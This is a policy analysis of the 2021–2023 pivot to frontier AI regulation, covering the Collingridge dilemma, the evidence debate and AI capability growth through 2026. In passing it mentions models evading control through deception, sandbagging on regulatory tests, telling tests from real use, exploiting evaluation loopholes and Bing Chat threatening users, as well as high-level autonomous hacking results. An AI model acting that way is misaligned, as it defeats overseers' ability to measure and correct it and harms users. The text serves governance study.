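# Was the 2021–2023 pivot to frontier AI regulation premature, overdue or mis-aimed?

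## What changed between 2021 and 2023, and what the three verdicts mean

Frontier AI regulation means legal rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models, those that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers and funders in AI governance moved from long-run questions to specific rules for these models, a shift this report calls the pivot. In 2020, few of the researchers most worried about advanced AI had specific rules to propose. By the end of 2023 they had proposed many, and governments on both sides of the Atlantic had begun to act on similar ones.

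California's governor then vetoed SB 1047, a bill similar to the proposals, and a new president rescinded the federal executive order. But other rules became law, and in 2026 a US administration that had rejected the approach began asking for early access to new models. People who agree on these facts still disagree about whether they show that the pivot was premature, overdue or mis-aimed.

### A field that held back

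Dafoe (2019), a political scientist who then led the Centre for the Governance of AI, divided the field into four clusters: the technical landscape (what AI can do and how fast it improves), politics within and between states, ideal governance, and policy, which meant turning long-term goals into near-term action. The field therefore included policy but consisted mostly of research.

Dafoe's later essay *AI Governance* (2020) gives a reason for this. It took the international control of AI as a test case and predicted that any blueprint drawn up many years ahead was "almost guaranteed to fail". Dafoe drew a comparison with nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped others foresee an arms race, but the attempt at international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, the technical details of making a bomb and the tempers of particular negotiators, none of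 which Wells could have known. Dafoe guessed that about 80% of the value of governance research lay in the competence, credibility and connections that experts could use when the moment came, rather than in written answers. This argument is about timing and leaves room for policy later, so the pivot could have been Dafoe's plan in action if 2023 was the right moment.

The main funder, a foundation then called Open Philanthropy and now Coefficient Giving, reasoned similarly. It began supporting the field in 2015 and at first concentrated on institutions and talent, according to its *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. An earlier summary of its grants, *Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking so far*, described the long-run issues as speculative and perhaps intractable until later. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy there, wrote in 2021 that it was hard to know which policy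 goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. Being unsure whether a policy would help or harm is a decent reason not to lobby for it.

### From ChatGPT to the executive order

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached 100 million users in under two months. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, credit the launch with making policymakers aware of the technology's potential harms. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.

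Muehlhauser's change of mind is the clearest record of the pivot. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, published in April 2023, Muehlhauser (2023) recalled the doubts of two years before, wrote that much had changed, and listed twelve measures, including export controls on the most capable models, licences to assemble large clusters of advanced chips and to develop frontier models, independent safety testing, incident reporting, and a means of shutting down large training runs quickly. Muehlhauser warned that none of the ideas had "gotten sufficient scrutiny" or was ready for immediate implementation, and that any of them might do net harm. Muehlhauser, who also disclosed a seat on the board of the AI developer Anthropic, published them anyway because many people were asking for proposals. That demand, at a time when few proposals were finished, makes it harder to argue that researchers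 simply picked their moment.

Industry joined in when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023 that government intervention would be critical (O'Brien 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). He wanted a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* quotes this proposal and criticises it as insufficient. The Centre for the Governance of AI recommended a milder measure, requiring developers to report training runs above a certain size, in its *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 submission to the White House science office.

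Governments acted in the second half of 2023. In July, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. On October 30, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training). In November, at the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, 28 governments, including China's, signed a declaration that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. In December, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on an AI Act with a special category for the largest models.

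### What the July 2023 paper proposed

The text critics and supporters argued about was *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 people from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It starts with a definition, sets out three problems that follow, and proposes a regulatory scheme to address them.

The definition starts from the foundation model, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. A frontier model is a highly capable foundation model that *could* have capabilities that pose severe risks to public safety. The examples are helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing tailored disinformation with little instruction, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A capability counts as dangerous only if it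 adds significantly to what people could already do without the model, an idea now usually called uplift.

The word "could" extends the definition to models that have not been shown to be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues stated that the foundation models then deployed did "not yet appear to possess dangerous capabilities" of this severity. They argued that because nobody could predict when such capabilities would arrive, regulators should assume the next generation might have them. They offered 10^26 FLOP as one possible dividing line, conceded that their definition was too imprecise for law, and noted that some of them preferred to define the frontier by novelty rather than danger.

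Why would ordinary regulation of AI's uses, in hospitals or power stations say, not do? The paper gives three problems.

- Unexpected capabilities. Overall performance improves smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills can appear suddenly (the authors acknowledged a dispute about this). Users also find new abilities after release, through further training, better prompts or added tools. A regulator who inspects only known uses will miss them.
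- Deployment safety. Developers cannot yet specify reliably how a model should behave, and users find ways around its refusals. Often the same output is harmless in one setting and harmful in another that the developer never sees.
- Proliferation. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one is far cheaper, so many more people can misuse a model than can build it. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, the numbers that make up a trained model. Within about a week users had posted them publicly.

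A rule that applies only at the point of use comes too late if a dangerous ability can go unnoticed, get past safeguards and spread too far to be recalled. The paper therefore concludes that regulation has to cover development, release and the period after release.

They then described three building blocks for regulation. The first is a process for setting safety standards that involves experts, companies and civil society. The second is visibility through disclosure duties, audits and whistleblower protection, so that regulators know what developers are building. The third is compliance, with increasingly strict options that run from voluntary certification, to a supervisory authority that can issue fines, to licensing, which requires a developer to get official permission to release a frontier model and perhaps to train one.

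The paper suggested four initial standards for developers. They should assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning whether it reliably does what its user or developer intends. Outside experts should check the work. The terms of release should depend on the results, ranging from no extra restriction to no release and possibly deletion of the model. Developers should repeat the assessment in lighter form after release, for example every three months.

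The paper anticipated much of the later case against it. It warned that "premature government action could risk ossification" and that heavy burdens could slow the research that makes models safer. It also warned that regulators might lack the expertise to stand up to industry, that power could concentrate in licensed firms, and that governments could abuse their powers. It considered licensing warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and said that imposing it on the models of the day might be excessive. Yet it concluded that uncertainty about the best approach "should not impede immediate action". Taken together, its advice was to develop standards and give regulators visibility immediately while keeping licensing in reserve, but much of the public argument focused on licensing.

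### Three verdicts that evidence could count against

"Premature" means that the proposals came before they could do good. If that is right, rules written in 2023 should turn out to cover harmless models or exempt dangerous ones, because nobody yet knew where to draw the line. The proposals should also have caused political losses that outlast the rules, either lost allies or later, better proposals that fail because of the earlier ones. A veto alone is weak evidence, since most bills fail. An early rule that still fits after several generations of models would count against the verdict, as would former opponents reviving an idea they had helped defeat.

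"Overdue" means that the proposals came too late or were too weak. Judging whether they came too late is mostly a matter of comparing two dates: when models first gave serious uplift, or acted against the intentions of those responsible for them in ways that were hard to stop, and when a binding rule first obliged a developer to do something about it. If Anderljung and colleagues were right about the models of mid-2023, it was not yet too late then, and a verdict based on lateness has to rest on what happened afterwards. The verdict can also rest on weakness. After the executive order, Anderljung and Korinek pointed out that it was unclear what, if anything, officials could do if the government learned that a dangerous model was about to be released without adequate safeguards.

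"Mis-aimed" combines three claims, each of which could be wrong independently of the others: that the proposals picked the wrong danger, the wrong trigger for deciding which models a rule covers, or the wrong legal instrument. Critics attacked the choice of instrument first. Howard, who had given feedback on the white paper, published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) within days of its release. It argues that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose tool, whether it is a pen, a computer or an AI model, so the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the full model from the public. According to Howard, doing so would give enormous power to the few firms with full access and give everyone else a motive to steal a model or train their own. Howard would regulate high-risk applications instead, arguing that a model cannot do harm until someone uses it.

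The dispute depends mainly on that last premise, which is empirical. The white paper replies that thieves can take a model before release and that developers use models internally, so serious harm from unreleased models would count against Howard. Other critics doubted that licensing would work at all. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argued that restricting who may build leading models benefits only incumbents. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, found that simply applying the kind of approval used for medicines suits frontier AI poorly, partly because it is hard to define the regulated product.

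The three verdicts can all be true, each of a different part of the programme. One could hold that reporting duties were overdue, licensing premature and a threshold based on computation mis-aimed. Toner and Fist, summarising workshops held in summer 2023, called measures to improve the government's visibility "shovel-ready" but thought it premature to write specific model assessments into law. Fist also co-wrote the white paper, as did the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. At a September event, transcribed in Brookings' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Hadfield said that registration of large models could come quickly and that nobody should jump straight to licensing.

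It is harder to tell a premature rule from a mis-aimed one. Suppose a threshold misses the models that matter. The rule was premature if the same kind of rule, drafted two years later with better knowledge, would have caught them, and mis-aimed if no amount of waiting would have helped.

### What else people could have done in 2023

All three verdicts compare the pivot with what would have happened otherwise, so they mean little unless one says what that is. If the researchers had kept quiet, ChatGPT would still have made AI a political subject, Altman would still have asked for licences, and the European Parliament would still have had its draft law. Anyone who calls the pivot overdue has to name a stronger rule that a legislature would have passed, and anyone who calls it mis-aimed has to name a better target that could have won similar support. There were three realistic alternatives.

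One was to wait. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the Brookings audience that the United States already had 434 federal agencies, several of which were regulating AI in medicine, cars and drones. He said the country should use those agencies and self-regulation before adding a new layer. Representative Ted Lieu wanted an expert commission first, and some time to see which of the predicted harms occurred.

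Another option was to build institutions only. Hadfield described a national registry of large models as a "seed crystal" from which an agency could grow. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* favoured incident reporting and third-party audits under government oversight, so that officials could learn about the risks without a drastic increase in capacity. More recently, Winter and Bullock (2026) take a similar position in *Radical Optionality*, which advises building up government while avoiding overregulation in the short term. This approach overlaps heavily with the first two building blocks of the white paper, so the remaining disagreement is over whether the white paper did damage by also mentioning licences.

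The third was to push harder, for the pause or for licences straight away, while the leading company was asking for them. That opportunity was real but brief. By May 2025 Altman was back before the Senate with a message that Fortune (2025) described as "worlds away" from his 2023 testimony. The loss of that support counts against waiting. How much it counts depends on whether the support would have survived a bill with strict, enforceable requirements, and the skeptics had grounds to doubt that it would. Even in July 2023, when Axios (2023) surveyed the fight over licensing, Microsoft acknowledged in its own blueprint that one of the first challenges would be defining a highly capable model.

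### Timeline

- September 2020: Dafoe publishes *AI Governance*.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 22, 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its call for a six-month pause.
- April 17, 2023: Muehlhauser publishes twelve ideas for US policy.
- May 16, 2023: Altman testifies before a Senate subcommittee.
- July 2023: Anderljung and colleagues publish *Frontier AI Regulation*.
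- July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- November 2023: 28 governments sign the Bletchley Declaration.
- December 2023: EU negotiators reach a provisional agreement on the AI Act.

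## Acting early or waiting: the Collingridge dilemma

The timing of the pivot raises an old problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, argued that controlling a technology is difficult whether people start early or late. Early on, they can still change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*).

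Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later these effects were obvious, but so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, notes that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. Those same steps entrench the technology, so waiting to learn its effects makes it harder to control.

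Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, rather than to forecast better, because he thought people make decisions about technology in ignorance, without even a list of the possible outcomes. A decision is easy to correct if, when it is wrong, "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and does little damage before someone fixes it. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling list related advice, such as keeping several options open, choosing technologies that tolerate error, and making experts less dogmatic. They add that many small units leave more options than a few very large ones.

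For AI, this advice does not clearly favour either side. A legislature can repeal a reporting duty fairly easily, but a licensing agency is harder to abolish because it has staff, and licensed firms that may want to keep it. But leaving a technology alone can also have permanent results. Once users had posted the weights of LLaMA in 2023, Meta could not take them back. The preference for many small units also counts against any licensing scheme that leaves the field to a few companies, as Howard feared would happen.

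Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that early on nobody can tell how much to spend on it. To monitor air pollution in 1908, for example, someone would have had to know that it needed monitoring. The mistakes may also turn out to be trivial, and a less flexible course can be better when a problem is urgent. Croy concludes that ignorance comes in degrees. People in 1990 could say far more about the consequences of the electric car than people in 1908 could about the car. Knowledge of AI's consequences in 2023 was somewhere in between. Supporters of the pivot knew some things to test for because they could name harms they feared, such as help with biological weapons, but they could not say when those harms would come or what sort of model would cause them.

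People often mention the dilemma together with the pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) defines as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology. The two problems need different solutions. A legislature that could pass a law in a week would have no pacing problem, but it would still not know what to put in the law. Letting an agency update technical rules speeds up lawmaking, but it helps with Collingridge's dilemma only if the agency also learns more about the technology.

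### The evidence dilemma

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 asked for a scientific report on advanced AI. The resulting *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which 96 experts contributed to, gives the problem a new name, the "evidence dilemma". According to the report, measures that policymakers take on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk.

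In the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) changed the emphasis, warning that acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions and that some interventions may do harm. Collingridge worried mostly about technologies becoming hard to change. On this account rules can too, which makes a mistaken early rule more serious than a wasted effort. Neither edition recommends a policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took up the same dilemma and suggested that governments can gather evidence while changing incentives so that companies bear more of the cost of harm, for example by encouraging insurance.

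In American politics, the dispute has been over how much evidence a rule needs. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had told him there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published the same year by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, argued that the risks used to justify "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". It asked for research on marginal risk, an idea close to uplift, and for a blueprint matching policy responses to different conditions.

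Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers study what is easy to measure. A clean record is also weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen; the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it. Industries have also used calls for more research to delay regulation. The paper quotes a doctor who told Congress in 1965, during the fight over tobacco, that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence".

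They also pointed out that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, which the article did not disclose. Readers should know that, but it does not make the argument wrong.

In the more useful part of their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they do it, for example by making them register large models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process rules, including whistleblower protection. By their February 2025 count, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one, a government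 institute for AI.

The two groups therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani's group also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that the group gave regulators no particular role in them. Both positions would allow reporting duties before licences. Casper and colleagues dismiss the cost too quickly. They call the downside of registration "practically negligible", which is plausible for a form that a few large companies fill in. But their list also includes mandatory outside assessments and a power for courts to compare one developer's safety documents with another's. Those comparisons could determine who pays damages, so companies would have good reason to treat them as more than paperwork.

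### A worked example

A small model makes the choice between acting and waiting easier to see. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose a well-aimed rule that is in force before the danger arrives is worth 100, and any rule costs 10 whether or not it works. Let *a* be the probability that an early rule is well aimed. A later rule is always well aimed, because by then people know what to regulate, but with probability *q* the danger arrives before it. Then:

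- acting early is worth 100*a* − 10;
- waiting is worth 100(1 − *q*) − 10.

Acting early is better when *a* + *q* is above 1. Suppose *a* is 0.4, so the early rule will probably miss and acting early is worth 30. If *q* is 0.3, waiting is worth 60 and is clearly better. If *q* is 0.7, waiting is worth only 20, so lawmakers should pass the early rule anyway.

If lawmakers follow Collingridge's advice and have a 0.5 probability of correcting a mis-aimed early rule in time, the chance of having a good rule when it matters rises from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The value of acting early then rises to 60, which equals the value of waiting if the danger is slow and is three times the value of waiting if it is fast.

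| | *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 60 | 20 |
| Act early, no correction | 30 | 30 |
| Act early, correction in time with probability 0.5 | 60 | 60 |
| Act early, correction as likely as a new rule (1 − *q*) | 72 | 48 |

In the bottom row, which matters most for the argument over the pivot, lawmakers can fix a bad early rule as easily as they could have passed a new one later. Acting early then always beats waiting, by 100*aq*, because it adds a chance of getting the rule right the first time. An extra penalty of 10 for each correction does not change the order in either column. So anyone who argues for waiting has to show that a mistaken early rule either makes the later one harder to get or does a good deal of harm in the meantime, and skeptics of the pivot claim both.

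The model leaves out the political damage of a failed attempt. A vetoed bill protects nobody, and it may lose allies or give opponents practice. The model also assumes that the danger will come. If there is only a small chance of that, the 100 shrinks while the 10 does not. Finally, it assumes that knowledge arrives with time, which Casper and colleagues deny. If nobody has to collect the evidence, the later rule may be no better aimed than the early one.

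The two probabilities are not independent, because fast progress raises *q* and probably lowers *a*. The speed of AI is therefore a reason to act before the danger comes, but also a reason to expect the rule to miss its target. The answer can also differ between proposals. A reporting duty has a high *a*, because the reports can be useful even if officials guess the danger wrong, and it imposes little burden. Licensing requires a much better idea of which models are dangerous, and does more harm if that idea is wrong.

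### The Red Flag Acts

Opponents of early regulation often cite Britain's Red Flag Acts, above all the Locomotive Act of 1865, as bad early rules that lawmakers were slow to correct. The 1865 Act required a crew of three for any self-propelled vehicle on the road, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The speed limit was four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns. Parliament had steam traction engines in mind, some of which weighed 12 to 14 tons, but the Act covered anything that moved by "other than Animal Power", so it also applied to the light motor cars that engineers developed in the 1880s. Parliament did not drop the flag and raise the limit to 14 miles an hour until 1896, and many people have since blamed the Acts for Britain losing its lead in cars to France, Germany and the United States.

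The case is a weak warning against acting on speculation. Traction engines had already killed people by 1865, and Members of Parliament discussed this. Some of the error was also foreseeable, since one member argued in the debate that slow engines would block traffic more than fast ones, and that ten miles an hour might be better than two. The damage is uncertain too. *Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021) includes the early car industry among examples that are often cited and always contested. Benz and Daimler introduced the petrol car between 1882 and 1886, so the Acts could have held back petrol cars in Britain for about ten to fourteen years, not the full thirty-one.

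The Acts also differ in scope from the 2023 proposals. Parliament defined the machines so broadly that the Acts covered small, fairly harmless ones as well as heavy ones. A rule limited to frontier models is more likely to miss a dangerous small model than to burden a harmless one.

The analogy does hold for how long the correction took. Critics were openly mocking the restrictions by the 1870s, but the law lasted another two decades. Horse-carriage operators and railway companies had lobbied for it and gained from it. Anyone designing a rule for AI would do well to ask who will profit if the rule turns out to be wrong, and licensed incumbents are an obvious candidate.

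American steamboat law shows that an overly weak rule can also be slow to improve. Congress required inspections in 1838, after a boiler explosion on the *Moselle* left about 150 people dead or missing, but it did not define what counted as safe. It added detailed boiler standards in 1852, after another disaster, and created a central inspection service only in 1871, again after many deaths. If AI law improves at that speed, the 0.5 in the example is too optimistic.

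### Rules that do not depend on the technology, and rules that wait for a trigger

Policy designers have tried two ways around the dilemma. One is to write rules that work under any technical approach, such as transparency duties and whistleblower protection. The other is to write conditional or "if-then" rules, which a legislature passes now but which take effect only when a stated condition is met, such as a model reaching a certain test score. Both were available in 2023. The white paper's second building block, visibility for regulators, mostly fits the first approach, and its advice to make the terms of release depend on test results is close to the second.

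In *A Moving Target*, a July 2025 essay, the AI policy writer Leicht doubts that either is enough. He was glad that senators had just voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but he did not think anyone knew enough to write comprehensive regulation. By his account, the drafters of the EU AI Act first targeted deployed applications, then had to add rules for general-purpose models, and then saw developers turn to inference scaling, which means letting a model compute for longer when it answers. Eguiluz and colleagues see the same law as an answer to Collingridge because it provides regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under supervision. Sandboxes help companies adapt their products to the law, but do not help when the law itself is aimed at the wrong thing.

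Leicht also thinks nobody can foresee the next change. Chip ownership reveals little, since owners can use their chips for almost anything. Effects on jobs and growth are easier to interpret, but they may show up too late if one modest improvement pushes a model past an important threshold. In the worked example's terms, Leicht is saying that *a* is low and *q* may be high. This supports his doubts about comprehensive rules, but it doesn't show that waiting would be better.

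Leicht argues that rules that hold under any approach are too small for the problem, because a rule that ignores the technical details can't deal with whatever advanced AI turns out to need. Even liability law, which looks general, fits ordinary products better than systems that act on their own. Leicht also argues that such rules attract little political support, because a politician who hears that AI is the most dangerous technology ever, and that the remedy is a reporting requirement, has little reason to take up the cause.

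One reply to the first complaint is that nobody has to choose between transparency and something stronger. Leicht himself calls these measures a clear improvement and says they help people see which technical approach is winning. That makes a later rule more likely to be well aimed, which is the main way an early rule could help it. The second complaint is partly empirical, and events soon counted against it. Later in 2025 California enacted SB 53, which relies largely on transparency, a year after the stronger SB 1047 failed. But Leicht had conceded that small demands can win many supporters. His point was about champions, the few politicians willing to do the groundwork, and one state law is too little evidence to show whether small demands attract enough of them.

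Outside evaluation, a common part of such schemes, raises the question of who pays the evaluators and for what. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which governments set targets and private regulators compete to check AI companies against them. Paying regulators only when they caught a company behaving unsafely worked badly in the model, because a regulator good enough to make companies behave safely would find nothing and earn nothing, and so would have no reason to pay for good tests. Paying regulators unless they missed something they should have found worked better. But this requires a government competent enough to notice what they missed, so the state would still have to build expertise.

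Measurement is a harder problem for if-then rules. Leicht argues that any trigger will be either vague, such as the judgment of an expert panel, or so specific that companies can manipulate it. A developer could train a model to do well on a test that brings a reward, or get it to underperform on one that brings regulation, which researchers call sandbagging. Later evidence mostly supports his argument. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models were more often distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

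A partial answer is to change what happens when a test is inconclusive. The first *International AI Safety Report* described two kinds of safety framework: one in which new evidence of risk triggers protective measures, and another in which the developer must provide evidence of safety before release, so that doubt counts against release. In 2025 several developers voluntarily did something similar to the second, releasing models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Under this approach some harmless models will carry unnecessary restrictions, and it still fails if a dangerous model performs so poorly in tests that nobody doubts its safety.

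Leicht's other objection is that lawmakers get little political credit for a law that does nothing for years, particularly when voters want action on AI. That seems right, but an if-then rule can also weaken opposition. People who think the danger is remote expect the rule to stay dormant, so they have less reason to fight it, while people who think the danger is near get a rule that will be in place when it comes. Both groups can support the law despite disagreeing about when the danger will arrive, as long as they trust the condition that triggers it.

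## Whether AI capabilities grew as fast as the 2023 warnings implied

In the worked example, the case for acting early got stronger as *q* increased, where *q* is the probability that the danger arrives before a later, better-informed rule. Supporters of the pivot thought *q* was high. People who called for urgent rules in 2023 usually made three claims: AI systems would quickly become more capable, dangerous capabilities would appear within a few generations of models, and serious harm would follow before governments could react. Each claim could be true even if the next was false. A model can get much better at mathematics without helping criminals, and a model that can break into company networks does little harm while only security staff can use it.

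The warnings are hard to judge because few of them included dates. Anderljung and colleagues advised assuming that the next generation of models might be dangerous. That was a precaution under uncertainty, and it could have been sensible even if those models had turned out harmless. A fairer test is whether the fast progress they expected, and the danger within a few years, had occurred by the end of 2026.

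### Progress was faster than most forecasters expected

METR, a research group that measures how well AI models work on their own, compares models by the length of the tasks they can finish about half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, that length was about five minutes. METR estimated in March 2025 that the figure for the best models had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the best model of April 2026 would have managed tasks of a little over three hours.

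In hacking, at least, progress seems to have been faster than METR's trend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked this skill since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models of spring 2024 could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and no model could complete an expert-level one before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks. It also sometimes finished a simulated attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The comparison with METR's trend is rough because one simulation can't represent all work, but these results show no sign of a slowdown.

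Models made a similar jump in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that Epoch AI, a research group, released in November 2024, when the leading models solved under 2% of them. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd, who writes about AI and expects faster progress than most, had predicted 32% for the end of that year.

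That miss is part of a wider comparison Todd made between several groups' forecasts and 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Forecasts that allowed six to 18 months for what they promised in six would have done pretty well.

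Todd argued in March 2025 that four sources of progress would all keep working through 2028: training on more data with more computation, reinforcement learning (training by reward), letting models compute for longer when they answer, and building software around models so that they can act as agents. All four have kept working so far, but Todd's numerical forecasts, which he presented as just a continuation of the trend, were wrong.

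This exercise is limited evidence. It covers forecasts from 2025 onwards, so it does not directly test the warnings of 2023. Revenue measures how much people pay for AI, which is only loosely related to what AI can do. Todd had also already argued in public that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and the result favours that view. Still, the FrontierMath error is large enough to be hard to explain away, and the forecast was Todd's own. A legislature that had relied on the superforecasters' predictions would have thought it had more time than it did.

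The result also counts against a common argument against the pivot, that company leaders talked up the speed of AI progress to make their products sound important. They may have done so, but they were closer to the truth about that speed than people with no product to sell. They could still have been wrong about policy, where they had a more obvious interest.

### Claude Mythos Preview

For most of the period, the claim that AI had dangerous capabilities rested on tests that were hard to interpret. In 2025, for example, developers added safeguards against biological misuse because they could not rule out the danger. The evidence became much more concrete in April 2026.

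On April 7 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that over a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human steering. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also found several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, that together could give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. Maintainers had fixed the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws before Anthropic described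 them.

Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at writing and reasoning about code. This fits the first of the three problems described in the white paper, that dangerous abilities can emerge as a by-product of general improvement. An official who inspected only the uses the company advertised would have seen a good programming assistant and missed the dangerous abilities.

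Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems, rather than releasing it generally. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It planned to develop safeguards on a less capable model first, and aimed eventually to release models as strong as Mythos to everyone. In October 2026 it opened a larger programme, which also covers newer Mythos models and has three tiers of access for security professionals who qualify. The White House began asking developers for early access to new models.

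A company that calls its own product too dangerous to release is also advertising it, so outside evidence matters. AISI tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic.

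These results supported a narrower claim than the headlines made. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. The simulation had no defenders and few defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. The model also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial control systems. It got stuck on the sections involving ordinary office computers, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

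Some observers took this as a reason to doubt the alarm. In *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, Quinn judged the question unsettled because the model was strong on isolated tasks but weaker on long chains of them. That was a fair reading of the April results, but it was soon out of date. About a month after the launch, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

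AISI did not address the larger doubt, about well-defended networks, until December. By then it had built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. It has much stronger defences, and its designers did not deliberately include a way to break in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

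| Model | Simulation | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

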